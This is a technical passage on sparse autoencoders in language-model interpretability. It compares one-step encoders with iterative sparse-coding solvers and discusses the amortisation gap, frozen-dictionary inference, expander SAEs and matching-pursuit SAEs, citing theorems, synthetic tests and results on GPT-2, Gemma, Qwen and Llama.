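The main obstacle to using a full S is memory. In 32-bit numbers, S takes up about 1.1 gigabytes. Training with the usual Adam optimiser takes roughly four times that, because it also requires storing a gradient and two extra numbers for each parameter. The size of S also grows with the square of the number of latents. In 2024, Gao and colleagues at OpenAI trained a TopK SAE with 16 million latents on activations from GPT-4, and a full S for that SAE would have more than 10¹⁴ entries.

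Residual feedback avoids this problem because its computation grows in proportion to the number of latents. Each correction takes about as much computation as one more encoder pass, so an encoder with two corrections takes about three times as much as the standard one. A language model with two billion parameters needs on the order of two billion multiplications per token, so each pass adds only about 2 per cent to the computation of running the model. On Gregor and LeCun's image patches, one learned correction roughly halved the distance to the solver's code. If a correction had a similar effect in an SAE, many users would accept the extra computation.

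Training is a bigger expense. Leask, Nanda and Al Moubayed (2025), in *Inference-Time Decomposition of Activations (ITDA)*, note that SAEs cost so much to train that most academic researchers rely on published ones, which exist only for a limited set of models with up to 27 billion parameters. Tripling the encoder's part of that cost would matter to these researchers, though a large company could still afford to train SAEs.

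### Training at scale

In *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023), Bricken, Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic helped establish the SAE as an interpretability tool. They studied a one-layer transformer whose MLP (the part of the layer that processes each token separately) has 512 neurons. They tried several classic dictionary learning methods before settling on the SAE. One of their two reasons was that an SAE scales easily to very large datasets, which they considered necessary for finding the features of a model trained on varied text. They used 8 billion activations and found that more data made the features subjectively sharper and easier to interpret.

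This is a good reason not to run a solver to convergence on every input, but it doesn't justify stopping at one step. At the sizes used above, a single encoder pass over 8 billion activations takes 3 × 10¹⁷ multiplications, and a solver with 100 iterations would take about 100 times as many. A three-step encoder trains on small batches by gradient descent, just as an SAE does, and its computation also grows in proportion to the data. Gao and colleagues trained on 40 billion tokens, and the same arithmetic applies at that scale.

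A one-step encoder makes some repairs easier. Bricken and colleagues found that some latents stopped activating during training. They revived these latents by resetting their encoder weights to match inputs that the SAE reconstructed poorly. Each latent in a one-step encoder has its own row of weights, so resetting that row doesn't change the other latents' pre-activations. An encoder with an inhibition matrix would also need new entries for the reset latent's effect on every other latent.

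### Simpler circuits

Bricken and colleagues also wanted features that would support basic circuit analysis, the study of how parts of a network combine to produce its behaviour. A one-step encoder simplifies part of this analysis because a latent's pre-activation is a linear function of the activation vector. That vector is often a sum of contributions from earlier parts of the network, so a researcher can calculate how much each part adds to the pre-activation by taking the inner product of its contribution with the latent's encoder row.

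Corrections complicate this because a latent's weight then depends on which other latents are active. The code is still linear as long as the same latents stay active at every step, so attribution remains possible, but it is valid only near the given input. Monitoring also takes more computation. Checking one latent of a ReLU or JumpReLU SAE takes one row of the encoder, or 2,304 multiplications at the width above, whereas a corrected encoder must first compute the competing latents. TopK already lacks this advantage, since a latent's weight depends on whether it ranks among the k largest.

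Even in a standard SAE, training shapes the encoder rows to reduce interference as well as to detect features, so a row is not a clean description of a feature. For this reason, *Stitching SAEs of different sizes* (Bussmann and Leask, 2024) follows a suggestion by Neel Nanda and compares latents by their atoms rather than their encoder rows. A simple attribution is also of little use when the latent is active by mistake. If a one-step code includes an atom that another atom already explains, the circuit will include it too.

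### The argument for a weak encoder

Bricken and colleagues also avoided iterative methods because they might be "too strong" and recover features from the activations that the model itself cannot access. They argue that exact sparse inference is NP-hard and that a neural network is certainly not solving it. An SAE encoder resembles one of the model's own MLP layers, which also multiply by a matrix and apply a simple nonlinear function, so it should be about as good as the model at separating features in superposition. On this view, the weaker encoder filters out features that are mathematically present but play no part in what the model does.

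The same argument came up in July 2024 in the comments on Bussmann and Leask's post. One commenter argued that a single-layer encoder is underpowered for sparse coding and proposed adding layers or training the atoms to overlap less. Another replied that the encoder's simplicity was "in some ways a feature, not a bug", because a language model could not easily extract what a deep encoder finds. The first commenter agreed that features should not be too hard to extract but thought one layer was too conservative, since a language model does not have to extract everything in one step.

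That reply is convincing for deep models but much less so for the one-layer model that Bricken and colleagues studied. Gemma 2 2B has 26 layers, so after layer 12 it has about a dozen more in which it could separate a feature from others. In the one-layer model, the MLP activations go to the output through linear maps, apart from any normalisation and the final softmax, so there are no later layers to separate the features.

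NP-hardness also gives only limited support for a one-step encoder, because it applies to finding the smallest set of atoms for every possible input and dictionary. The L1 problem is convex, and an encoder with two corrections only approximates its solution. That encoder performs three rounds of multiplication and thresholding, which a model with several layers left could easily do. If the aim is to match the model's abilities, the number of layers after the SAE suggests a limit on the encoder's depth, which is well above one for most layers of a large model.

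A one-step encoder that can't separate two features at one layer may be able to do so at a later layer. If the model takes two layers to separate the features, they may already be separate in the activations two layers later, where a one-step SAE could recover them. This requires the model to separate the features and then keep them in its activations, so it fails when a later layer uses a feature in a computation without writing a clean copy of it back.

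Much of the disagreement is about what a latent should describe. In the three-atom example, when the input is atom 1, a neuron in the next layer that detects atom 2 by its inner product receives 0.8, although atom 2 is absent. If the model never corrects this interference, it affects the model's behaviour, and the one-step code, with its false weight on atom 2, fairly describes what the neuron receives. Someone who wants to predict the next layer's response might therefore prefer that code. A corrected code describes more accurately which features earlier layers put into the activation, so someone who wants to know what the model has represented should prefer it.

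A one-step encoder can also find features that the model doesn't use, because it can pick up any information that is easy to read from the activation, even if no later layer uses it. Bricken and colleagues offer a more direct check, which is to look at how an SAE's atoms affect the model's output. The SAE's training ignores these effects, so they provide independent evidence. The same check would work for features that only a stronger encoder finds. If changing such a feature alters the model's output in a way that fits the feature's apparent meaning, the model can probably access it.

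### When one step is enough

Suppose the goal is simply the best code for the L1 objective. Dorrell derives what that code must satisfy. For atoms of length 1, and leaving aside offsets for the mean of the data, it is

z = ReLU( Dᵀx − λ − (DᵀD − I)z )

An SAE encoder lacks only the last term, the inhibition between latents. If all the atoms are at right angles to each other, DᵀD equals I, so the last term is zero and one step gives the optimal code. This is only possible with at most as many atoms as there are dimensions.

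An SAE's encoder matrix can differ from Dᵀ, which slightly extends the range of cases it can handle. According to Dorrell, separate encoder and decoder weights can be enough when no two atoms have a positive inner product. Negative overlap between atoms cannot activate a false latent. With atoms (1, 0) and (−0.6, 0.8), for example, an input equal to the first atom has an inner product of −0.6 with the second, which the ReLU sets to zero.

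The result Dorrell cites for this case assumes extreme sparsity, and the two atoms also show why that assumption is needed. With λ = 0.1, the best weight for the first atom is 0.9 when it occurs alone at strength 1 and 0.75 when both atoms occur at strength 1. No single encoder row and offset gives the best weight for every combination of strengths, although the error approaches zero as λ does.

Even under this condition, the dictionary can have at most twice as many atoms as dimensions, because a space of m dimensions can contain at most 2m directions with no positive inner product between any two. The positive and negative directions of each axis reach that limit. For activations of 2,304 numbers, the limit is 4,608 atoms, so an SAE with 16,384 latents must have some atoms with positive inner products. Dorrell notes that a gap then remains in general. O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt (2025) prove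 in *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders* that an SAE encoder falls short even when accurate sparse inference is possible.

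## Measuring what the one-step encoder loses

How much an SAE encoder loses by stopping after one step depends on what it is compared with. The amortisation gap measures this loss by comparing the encoder's codes with those of a solver that uses the same dictionary.

### Defining the gap

For a code z, an input x and a dictionary D, let F(z; x, D) be the sparse coding objective. The amortisation gap of an encoder f is

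G(f, D) = average over x of [ F(f(x); x, D) − min_z F(z; x, D) ]

The second term is the lowest value any code can reach for that input, so G is never negative. G is zero only if the encoder finds an optimal code for practically every input.

Part of the gap comes from the form of the encoder, because even the best one-step encoder may leave some error. The rest comes from training, which may not find the best encoder. In *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders*, O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt define the gap using the best code an SAE encoder can predict, so their definition includes only the error due to the encoder's form. Experiments on trained SAEs measure both parts together.

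With synthetic data, researchers can also compare each code with the true one. The true codes of real activations are unknown, so researchers usually compare reconstruction errors at the same L0 instead. These measures can disagree because the wrong atoms can still reconstruct the input well.

### Why one step cannot recover every code

O'Neill and colleagues consider noiseless inputs x = Ds, where D has fewer rows (m) than columns (n). The true code s has at most k non-zero weights, with k at least 2, and any combination of up to k atoms can occur. They also assume that m is at least k log(n/k) and that D has the restricted isometry property, which roughly means that D nearly preserves the length of every sparse vector. Under these conditions, by compressed sensing theory, a solver can recover the code up to the signs of its weights. Their theorem is that an encoder made of one linear map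 and a ReLU cannot recover all these codes, so its amortisation gap is not zero.

For simplicity, the proof assumes that all the weights are positive. The pre-activations are W_enc Ds, so they depend on s only through the n × n matrix A = W_enc D. Because the input has only m dimensions, the rank of A is at most m.

1. Suppose only atom i is active, with weight a. Latent i must output a, so Aᵢᵢ = 1. Every other latent j must output zero, so Aⱼᵢ cannot be positive.
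2. Now activate atom j as well, with weight b. The pre-activation of latent i becomes a + Aᵢⱼb, and it still has to equal a. Therefore Aᵢⱼ = 0.
3. The same holds for every pair of atoms, so A is the identity matrix, which has rank n. But its rank is at most m, which is less than n.

The three colour atoms in a plane, (1, 0), (−1/2, √3/2) and (−1/2, −√3/2), show why the second step is necessary. If the encoder's rows equal the atoms, an input with a single colour gives exactly the right code, because the other two pre-activations are negative and the ReLU sets them to zero. But red and green together, each with weight 1, give (0.5, 0.5, 0) instead of (1, 1, 0). No other choice of rows fixes this, because the row for red would have to be at right angles to both green and blue, and in a plane only a row of zeros is.

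The proof leaves out the encoder's offsets, but including them would not help, because latent i must output a for every positive a, so its offset must be zero. The result also holds for JumpReLU and TopK, because the second step relies only on an active latent's pre-activation being passed on unchanged, and both do this. The restricted isometry property and the lower limit on m only ensure that a solver could succeed where the encoder fails, and the contradiction does not depend on them.

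### Why one step can still work on typical codes

The 2025 theorem is consistent with older results in which a one-step autoencoder recovers sparse codes. O'Neill and colleagues discuss such results by Rangamani and co-workers (2018) and Nguyen and co-workers (2019). These assume that the encoder's weights start close to the true dictionary and that the codes come from a suitable random distribution, and they guarantee only the right support with high probability, or an approximately right code. The 2025 theorem is that a one-step encoder cannot recover every allowed code exactly, so a single failure is enough to prove it.

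A small calculation shows how both can be true. Let the encoder's rows equal the atoms, let no two atoms have an inner product larger than μ in absolute value, and let every active weight lie between a_min and a_max. The pre-activation of an active atom is then at least a_min − (k − 1)μa_max, while that of an inactive atom is at most kμa_max. If

(2k − 1)μa_max < a_min

one threshold separates the two groups, and the encoder finds the right support every time. Its weights can still be wrong by up to (k − 1)μa_max, so the theorem holds as well. The theorem also allows arbitrarily small weights, for which this condition always fails unless the atoms are all at right angles.

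With three active atoms of equal weight, μ has to be below 0.2. Sixteen atoms in eight dimensions cannot meet this condition, because their largest inner product is always at least 0.26. Random codes are easier than the worst case, since positive and negative overlaps partly cancel. The theorem therefore proves that the gap exists but does not determine its size.

### Measuring the gap with known sources

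To measure it, O'Neill and colleagues generated data with 16 sources, 8 dimensions and exactly 3 active sources per input, whose weights they drew from a standard normal distribution. They compared four ways of getting a code:

- the one-step SAE encoder
- a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which adds a hidden layer to the encoder and keeps the linear decoder
- sparse coding, which optimises each code by gradient descent and learns its own dictionary
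- the SAE's dictionary with a solver in place of its encoder

They score the codes with the mean correlation coefficient (MCC). It pairs each true source with a different learned latent so that the total correlation is as high as possible, then averages the absolute correlations of the pairs. A score of 1 means the codes match except for scale. They also compute an MCC for the atoms.

The first test trained the encoders to predict the true codes directly, so it didn't involve the dictionary and could include only the SAE encoder and the MLP. An MLP with 1,024 hidden units scored about 0.1 higher than the SAE encoder. MLPs of every width passed the SAE's final score after about the same total computation, which suggests that the SAE was limited by its architecture rather than its size. The gap was slightly wider in a larger version of the test, with 1,000 sources, 200 dimensions and 20 active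 sources.

In the second test, the methods were given the true dictionary but not the codes. The MLP scored nearly 10 per cent higher than the SAE encoder, and the solver, starting from the SAE's codes, scored highest. This comparison slightly favours the solver because its objective includes an L1 penalty, while the training objective that O'Neill and colleagues give for the two encoders contains only the reconstruction error. With 16 atoms in 8 dimensions, many codes reconstruct the input equally well, and the L1 penalty favours the sparser ones.

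The third test is closest to how people use SAEs, because the methods had to learn both the codes and the dictionary. O'Neill and colleagues used 1,024 training inputs and repeated the test five times. The SAE, the MLP and the solver on the SAE's dictionary scored similarly on the codes, and sparse coding scored over 10 per cent higher. On the atoms, sparse coding and the MLP both scored about 10 per cent higher than the SAE. So using a stronger encoder during training improved the dictionary, but adding a solver after training hardly improved the codes.

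Part of sparse coding's lead may come from its formula allowing negative weights, rather than from iteration. Half of the true weights are negative, and the SAE encoder cannot output them if it ends in a ReLU, as it does in the proof. Even a latent that equals its source whenever the source is positive, and is zero otherwise, would have a correlation of only about 0.73 with it. The comparison between the SAE and the MLP does not have this problem if both end in the same function.

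Sparse coding's lead over the SAE also varied with the data. With 3 or 9 active sources, sparse coding beat the SAE for nearly all the combinations of source count and dimension count tested. Its lead was largest where compressed sensing theory predicts that recovery is possible. The MLP was only slightly better than the SAE, mainly with more dimensions. When some sources were much more common and stronger than others, as is probably true of features in language models, all the methods did worse at learning the codes and dictionary together, and sparse coding's lead shrank.

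### The same comparison on GPT-2

O'Neill and colleagues then trained three models on activations from layer 9 of GPT-2 Small, using 406 million tokens of web text. Each activation had 768 numbers, and each model had 16,896 atoms. One model was a locally competitive algorithm (LCA), a sparse coding method that took 100 gradient steps for each batch. Almost none of its weights were exactly zero, so they counted only weights above 0.00001 when computing its L0.

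| | SAE | MLP encoder | LCA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normalised squared error | 0.061 | 0.055 | 0.070 |
| L0 | 35.7 | 31.1 | 18.6 |
| Latents that never activate | 11% | 22% | None |
| Median interpretability score | About 0.6 | 0.83 | About 0.6 |

The MLP encoder reconstructed better than the SAE with fewer active latents. LCA had a higher error than the SAE but used about half as many latents, so the table does not show whether LCA or the SAE uses its atoms more efficiently.

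For the interpretability score, GPT-4o wrote a short explanation of a latent based on the ten tokens that activated it most strongly and the output tokens it made more or less likely. A second copy of GPT-4o used the explanation to predict which new examples would activate the latent. The score is the F1 of those predictions, which combines the share of predicted activations that were right with the share of real activations that were predicted.

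The MLP's score is evidence against the worry that a stronger encoder finds features nobody can interpret. But O'Neill and colleagues say that its advantage over the SAE still needs explaining, and they attribute LCA's lower score to poor tuning. They also report a Kruskal–Wallis statistic of 1,856, but the maximum possible with 500 latents from each of three methods is 1,499, so either the sample or the statistic differs from their description. The MLP, which has a hidden layer of 8,448 units, also needs more computation than the SAE, at about 149 million multiplications per pass compared with 13 million.

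### Solving on a frozen dictionary

All of those models learned their own dictionaries, so the results mix the effects of better inference and better atoms. Frozen-dictionary inference, also called inference-time optimisation, separates them:

1. Train an SAE as usual, keep its dictionary D and offset b_dec, and discard the encoder.
2. For each activation x, run a solver on x − b_dec without changing D. The user sets either the penalty λ or the number of active atoms.
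3. Compare the result with the encoder's at the same L0.

Any difference then comes from inference alone. If the solver limits the number of active atoms, it can only approximate the best set. A perfect solver would do at least as well, so the measured difference in reconstruction error is a lower bound on the true difference.

According to *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (Mendoza-Smith, 2026), Google DeepMind's interpretability team was the first to try this on SAE dictionaries, in 2024. They used gradient pursuit, which at each step adds the atom whose inner product with the residual is largest, then takes one gradient step on the weights of all the atoms chosen so far.

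On SAEs trained on a one-layer language model, gradient pursuit reconstructed activations clearly better than the SAEs' encoders did at the same L0. Reconstruction quality was measured as loss recovered, which is how well the language model predicts text when the reconstruction replaces the original activation. A score of 1 means it predicts as well as with the original activation, and 0 means it predicts no better than with a vector of zeros. A random dictionary did very badly with the same solver, so the good reconstruction depended on the trained atoms.

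The team also tried keeping the encoder's strongest latents and refitting only their weights. Gradient pursuit still reconstructed better, so it must also have selected a better set of atoms. The activations from gradient pursuit and the encoder matched closely when a latent was strongly active, but hardly at all when it was weakly active. The team inspected a few latents by hand and saw no obvious difference in interpretability, but did not compare them systematically.

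The best dictionary came from an SAE with an L0 of about 99. It beat the dictionaries of sparser SAEs even when the solver was limited to far fewer active atoms. Training an SAE at the sparsity that gives the most readable codes may therefore not produce the best dictionary.

### How much of the error a solver removes

Better inference seems to remove only a small part of an SAE's remaining error. In *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2025) split the error vector x − x̂ into linear error, which the best-fitting linear map predicts from x, and nonlinear error, which is the remainder. A direction that the SAE has not learned yet would mostly appear in the linear error.

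For SAEs of different widths on layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, with an L0 of about 60, the nonlinear error stayed at about 12 per cent of the activation variance, while the total error fell toward about 19 per cent as the SAEs got wider. Gradient pursuit on the frozen dictionaries increased the variance explained but reduced the nonlinear error very slightly. Predicting the nonlinear error from the outputs of SAEs at earlier layers reduced it more.

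If interference in the encoder caused most of the nonlinear error, gradient pursuit should have removed much more of it. The remaining error is more likely due to gaps in these dictionaries than to the greedy solver missing better codes. Engels and colleagues also trained a separate SAE on each part of the error. The SAE trained on the nonlinear part had worse reconstruction and less interpretable latents, which is consistent with this part containing fewer undiscovered features.

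### Expander SAEs

The gap can be much larger when the dictionary has an unusual structure. In Mendoza-Smith's expander SAEs, each atom has non-zero entries in only d of the m coordinates, at positions chosen at random and fixed before training, which saves storage. For Qwen2.5-3B, whose activations have 2,048 coordinates, atoms with 7 non-zero entries need 1/293 as many trained decoder values as ordinary atoms. The encoder is TopK with k = 64, and its rows are copies of the atoms.

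The solver was orthogonal matching pursuit, which also adds one atom at a time but refits all the chosen weights by least squares after each addition. The table gives the loss recovered at layer 12 of two language models. The dense SAEs have ordinary atoms, and their atom counts match the decoder sizes of the expander SAEs with d = 30 and d = 102.

| Model | Dictionary | Atoms | Encoder | Solver | Gain |
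|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | Expander, d = 7 | 16,384 | 0.828 | 0.901 | 0.073 |
| | Expander, d = 30 | 16,384 | 0.894 | 0.914 | 0.020 |
| | Expander, d = 102 | 16,384 | 0.919 | 0.933 | 0.014 |
| | Dense | 240 | 0.906 | 0.909 | 0.003 |
| | Dense | 816 | 0.945 | 0.952 | 0.007 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | Expander, d = 7 | 16,384 | 0.608 | 0.726 | 0.118 |
| | Expander, d = 30 | 16,384 | 0.707 | 0.765 | 0.058 |
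| | Expander, d = 102 | 16,384 | 0.758 | 0.798 | 0.040 |
| | Dense | 240 | 0.767 | 0.772 | 0.005 |
| | Dense | 816 | 0.873 | 0.880 | 0.007 |

The dense SAE with 240 atoms beats the expander SAE with d = 30 on both models when both use their encoders, but with the solver the expander SAE is slightly ahead on Qwen and almost level on Llama. Comparing only the encoders would have ranked the two dictionaries wrongly on Qwen.

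The small gains for the dense SAEs do not show that ordinary SAEs have a small gap. The dense SAEs have fewer atoms than dimensions, so a linear encoder can in principle cancel every overlap, and the theorem of O'Neill and colleagues does not apply. The gains for the expander SAEs may be large partly because their encoder rows have to equal the atoms, so training cannot adjust the rows to reduce interference as it can in an ordinary SAE.

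Mendoza-Smith trained an SAE on Pythia-70M that is a better guide to ordinary SAEs, with 4,096 atoms in 512 dimensions and free encoder weights. In that setting, the solver cut the relative reconstruction error by about a fifth, from 0.343 to 0.270. The SAE was trained on only 200,000 tokens, and an encoder trained on more data might have come closer to the solver.

Mendoza-Smith also tested how much of the improvement comes from better weights and how much from better atoms, using the expander SAE with d = 7 on the same model. The encoder's error was 0.570. Picking all 64 atoms at once by their inner products, as a TopK encoder does, and then refitting their weights reduced the error to 0.546. Picking them one at a time reduced it to 0.458. So about a fifth of the improvement came from the refit and most of it from looking at the residual before choosing the next atom. The one-at-a-time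 solver was much slower, processing about 13,000 tokens per second compared with the encoder's 1.8 million on the same graphics card.

### When the dictionary is wrong

All of these tests on language models measure reconstruction or its effect on the model's predictions. Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026) returned to synthetic data in *Stop Probing, Start Coding* to check whether a solver also finds the true sources. In their main tests, each input had 10 active sources, with weights between 0 and 1, out of a total that ranged from 50 to 10,000. A random matrix compressed the sources to about as many dimensions as compressed sensing requires, such as 47 for 100 sources.

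They also tested combinations of sources that had not occurred in training. The first source was active only with sources from one half of the list during training, and only with sources from the other half during the test. An encoder that had learned which sources usually occur together would make mistakes on this test, while a solver with the right dictionary would not.

FISTA with the true dictionary recovered the sources almost perfectly at every size, with an MCC of at least 0.95 on familiar combinations, so the data contained enough information to recover them. The MCC of SAEs stayed between about 0.2 and 0.5, even with more dimensions than the theory requires.

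More training data did not help the SAEs. Barin-Pacela and colleagues raised the number of training inputs from 100 to 100,000, with 100 sources. Dictionary learning with FISTA alternates between solving for the codes and updating the atoms, and its MCC rose from about 0.5 to 0.98 by 1,000 inputs. ReLU and TopK SAEs levelled off between 0.35 and 0.45, and the JumpReLU SAE fell from about 0.45 to below 0.1.

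Next they froze each SAE's dictionary and replaced the encoder with FISTA, starting either from zero or from the encoder's code. All three versions scored between about 0.15 and 0.4, while dictionary learning with FISTA reached 0.75 to 0.95 except when there were very many sources. They concluded that the SAEs' main problem was the dictionary. Its atoms had the right lengths but pointed in the wrong directions, and a solver cannot recover the true sources from wrong atoms, however well it minimises the objective.

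This is compatible with the gains on language models because a solver can use the wrong atoms to reconstruct an activation more accurately without getting closer to the features that produced it. *Diagnosing and Fixing Latent Recovery in Sparse Autoencoders* shows that even a correct dictionary and an exact reconstruction do not guarantee the true latents. Lower reconstruction error on a frozen dictionary is therefore weak evidence of better features.

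Some results by Barin-Pacela and colleagues together suggest that the encoder was the main problem for TopK SAEs with 100 sources, although the numbers come from separate tests. The TopK SAE learned good atoms, whose average cosine similarity with the true ones was 0.93, and FISTA on that dictionary had an MCC of about 0.87 on new combinations. But only about half of the latents that the TopK encoder activated were correct, and in the experiment with more data, the codes of TopK SAEs with 100 sources never scored above 0.45.

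The sparsity penalty also matters. The solver used λ = 0.1, which is 1,000 times the penalty used to train the SAEs. When Barin-Pacela and colleagues varied the solver's λ, its best score on ReLU and JumpReLU dictionaries with 5,000 sources was about 0.4. The encoder scored 0.25, and both were far below the score with the true dictionary. They did not vary the SAEs' own penalty in this test, and it may have been too weak. In the smaller tests, the ReLU and JumpReLU encoders activated about 90 per cent of their latents, so training had done little to make their codes sparse. TopK, which enforces sparsity directly, learned much better atoms with the same one-step encoder.

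At 5,000 sources, no method worked well. The atoms learned by SAEs and by FISTA had cosine similarities of only about 0.2 to 0.35 with the true ones. Dictionary learning at the scale of a real SAE is therefore a separate problem, which iterative inference did not solve here.

Barin-Pacela and colleagues trained classifiers to label texts from the codes of real activations. For Gemma 2 2B with 16,384 atoms, dictionary learning with FISTA averaged 95.8 per cent accuracy over eight datasets, compared with 94.6 for a TopK SAE and 95.6 for a classifier on the raw activations. Dictionary learning beat the SAE on all eight datasets. The experiment shows that solving for each input's code is practical at this size, but it changes both the dictionary and the inference method, and it includes no new combinations of features.

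### What the amortisation gap leaves out

People use "amortisation gap" both for the encoder's loss on a given dictionary and for everything an SAE loses compared with sparse coding. The two are easy to separate on synthetic data. Let E be the error in the codes compared with the true ones, D̂ the dictionary the SAE learned and D* the true dictionary. The total loss is then

E(encoder, D̂) − E(solver, D*) = [ E(encoder, D̂) − E(solver, D̂) ] + [ E(solver, D̂) − E(solver, D*) ]

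The first bracket is the amortisation gap, measured by the error in the codes. Frozen-dictionary inference measures only this part. The second bracket is the loss from the dictionary. The encoder does not appear in it but may still contribute to this loss, because D̂ was trained with the encoder.

A small example shows how an encoder can damage a dictionary. Suppose the atoms (1, 0) and (0.8, 0.6) are both correct, the input is the first atom and λ is 0.1. A solver restricted to non-negative weights returns (0.9, 0). The residual, (0.1, 0), is parallel to the first atom, so a gradient step on the dictionary changes only that atom's length, and rescaling undoes the change. An encoder whose rows equal the atoms returns (0.9, 0.7), which leaves a residual of (−0.46, −0.42). A gradient step of size 0.1 then tilts the first atom about 2 degrees away from its correct direction. Training also adjusts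 the encoder, which can remove this error but not every such error at once.

The cleanest evidence that a one-step encoder can harm the learned dictionary is the third test by O'Neill and colleagues. The MLP and the SAE had the same kind of decoder, but the MLP learned atoms that scored about 10 per cent higher. The difference between SAEs and dictionary learning with FISTA is larger, but those methods also differ in how they update the atoms, and perhaps in how strongly they enforce sparsity. TopK learned good atoms at 100 sources, so one step does not always harm the dictionary.

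Arranging the MCC scores from Barin-Pacela and colleagues by dictionary and inference method shows which comparison is missing.

| Dictionary | One-step encoder | FISTA |
|---|---|---|
| Learned by an SAE | 0.15–0.4 | 0.15–0.4, up to 0.87 for TopK with 100 sources |
| Learned with FISTA | Not tested | 0.75–0.95, about 0.3 with 10,000 sources |
| True | Not tested | At least 0.95 on familiar combinations |

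One could fill the empty cells by freezing a good dictionary and training a one-step encoder on it. If the encoder came close to FISTA, most of the harm would arise during training, so a solver or a deeper encoder would be worth the computation only while the dictionary is being learned, and a one-step encoder could replace it afterwards. If the encoder stayed far behind, users would need the stronger encoder every time they computed a code. The second test by O'Neill and colleagues comes closest to this experiment. The SAE encoder did worst in that test even with the true dictionary, but the test had only 16 sources.

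## Encoders that pick one atom at a time

A stronger encoder during training might give an SAE better atoms as well as better codes. Costa, Fel and colleagues (2025) tried this in *From Flat to Hierarchical* by replacing the encoder with matching pursuit, the greedy solver that Mallat and Zhang published in 1993. The same group tested this matching pursuit SAE (MP-SAE) on handwritten digits in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders* (2025). MP-SAE reconstructs activations better than one-step SAEs with the same number of active latents, but its latents have so far been less useful on language models.

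### The algorithm

Take an input x, an offset b and a dictionary whose atoms d₁, d₂, … have length 1. The encoder works as follows:

1. Start with the residual r = x − b and a code of zeros.
2. Compute the inner product of r with every atom, and pick the atom dⱼ with the largest.
3. Add that inner product, dⱼᵀr, to the weight of atom j.
4. Subtract (dⱼᵀr)dⱼ from r.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the chosen number of steps, T, is reached.

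The inner product is the weight that brings dⱼ alone closest to the residual. The final code has at most T active latents, so T takes the place of a sparsity penalty.

Training minimises the squared length of the last residual. Backpropagation passes through every inner product and subtraction, but not through the choice of atom, which doesn't change when the dictionary changes very slightly. An MP-SAE learns only the dictionary and the offset. It has no encoder matrix, thresholds or inhibition matrix, so it has about half as many parameters as an ordinary SAE of the same width.

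The subtraction performs explaining away by lowering the inner product of every other atom i by (dⱼᵀr)(dᵢᵀdⱼ), in proportion to its overlap with the atom just picked. Matching pursuit changes only one weight per step, whereas LISTA revises all the weights at every layer and can return any of them to zero. From the second step on, matching pursuit can never lower a weight, because the atom just picked has an inner product of zero with the new residual, so the largest inner product is never negative.

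An early mistake can therefore be permanent. Suppose the atoms are the earlier (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0.6, 0.6, 0.53), and the input is the sum of the first two, (1, 1, 0). Matching pursuit picks the third atom first, with a weight of 1.2, although it is absent from the input. It then adds the other two and stops making progress at weights of (0.28, 0.28, 1.2). ISTA with λ = 0.1 also gives the third atom the largest weight at first, but it ends at (0.86, 0.86, 0.07).

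Each step reduces the squared length of the residual by the square of the chosen inner product, so extra steps never make the reconstruction worse. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders* also states that the reconstruction converges to the best one the dictionary allows. Mallat and Zhang proved this for a rule that picks the inner product with the largest absolute value. The algorithm in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders* leaves out the absolute value, and in the example it stalls with a residual of length 0.64, although the three atoms span the whole space. *Cross-Modal Redundancy and the Geometry of Vision-Language Embeddings* (2026) uses the absolute-value rule, which can correct the third atom's weight over many steps but also allows negative weights. Stalling is less likely with a large overcomplete dictionary, where some atom usually has a positive inner product with the residual.

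### The argument from hierarchy

Costa and colleagues chose matching pursuit because SAEs suit features whose directions are all nearly orthogonal, and networks may not arrange related concepts that way. Park and co-workers reported in 2024 that in language models only general concepts and their more specific versions tend to be orthogonal, while concepts at the same level can overlap. *From Flat to Hierarchical* calls this conditional orthogonality: dᵢᵀdⱼ = 0 whenever i and j belong to different levels, with no restriction within a level.

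Suppose "animal" is the atom (1, 0, 0), "dog" is (0, 1, 0) and "cat" is (0, 0.8, 0.6). An input with animal at strength 0.7 and dog at strength 1 is (0.7, 1, 0), and its inner products with the three atoms are 0.7, 1 and 0.8. If the encoder's rows equal the atoms, a TopK encoder with k = 2 picks dog and cat, and no threshold shared by all atoms would remove cat and keep animal. Matching pursuit picks dog first, which leaves the residual (0.7, 0, 0). This is orthogonal to cat, so the second step picks animal and recovers the exact code. A one-step encoder could learn rows that separate these three atoms, but not every atom of an overcomplete dictionary.

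Matching pursuit always succeeds in this way if the levels are orthogonal and each level has at most one active atom. A level's active atom has a larger inner product with the residual than any other atom at that level, and subtracting it leaves the other levels unchanged. Matching pursuit can fail if two atoms at the same level are active. For example, if dog and cat are both present at strength 1, their inner products tie at 1.8, and matching pursuit gives one a weight of 1.8 and the other 0.36.

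Costa and colleagues argue more generally that matching pursuit promotes conditional orthogonality because each residual is orthogonal to the atom just picked. However, the next atom picked need not be orthogonal to that atom. In the example where matching pursuit stalled, the first two atoms picked had an inner product of 0.6.

### A synthetic tree

To test the argument, Costa and colleagues built a tree of 20 features in 20 dimensions. Eleven are parents, and three of the parents have three children each. Every input contains exactly one parent. If that parent has children, one of them is also active 60 per cent of the time, so the average L0 is 1.36. Features at different levels are orthogonal, and the researchers varied the overlap between siblings from 0 to 0.9.

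They compared the MP-SAE with three one-step SAEs. One used a ReLU. Another used BatchTopK, which keeps the largest entries across a whole batch, so L0 can differ between inputs. The third was a Matryoshka SAE, which must also reconstruct the input from only its first few latents, so those latents tend to learn general features.

With no overlap between siblings, the MP-SAE recovered the dictionary and codes exactly. The ReLU and BatchTopK SAEs mixed the parent's direction into the atoms of its children. This leads to feature absorption, which *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) studied in language models. In feature absorption, the latent for a general feature stays off, or is too weak, on some inputs that contain the feature, because a more specific latent covers part of it. The Matryoshka SAE sometimes avoided absorption, but it gave siblings negative overlaps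 that the true features did not have.

At an overlap of 0.3, the MP-SAE's codes were still exact. At 0.6, it recovered only part of the overlap between siblings. At 0.9, all the methods did badly, although the MP-SAE still separated parents from children.

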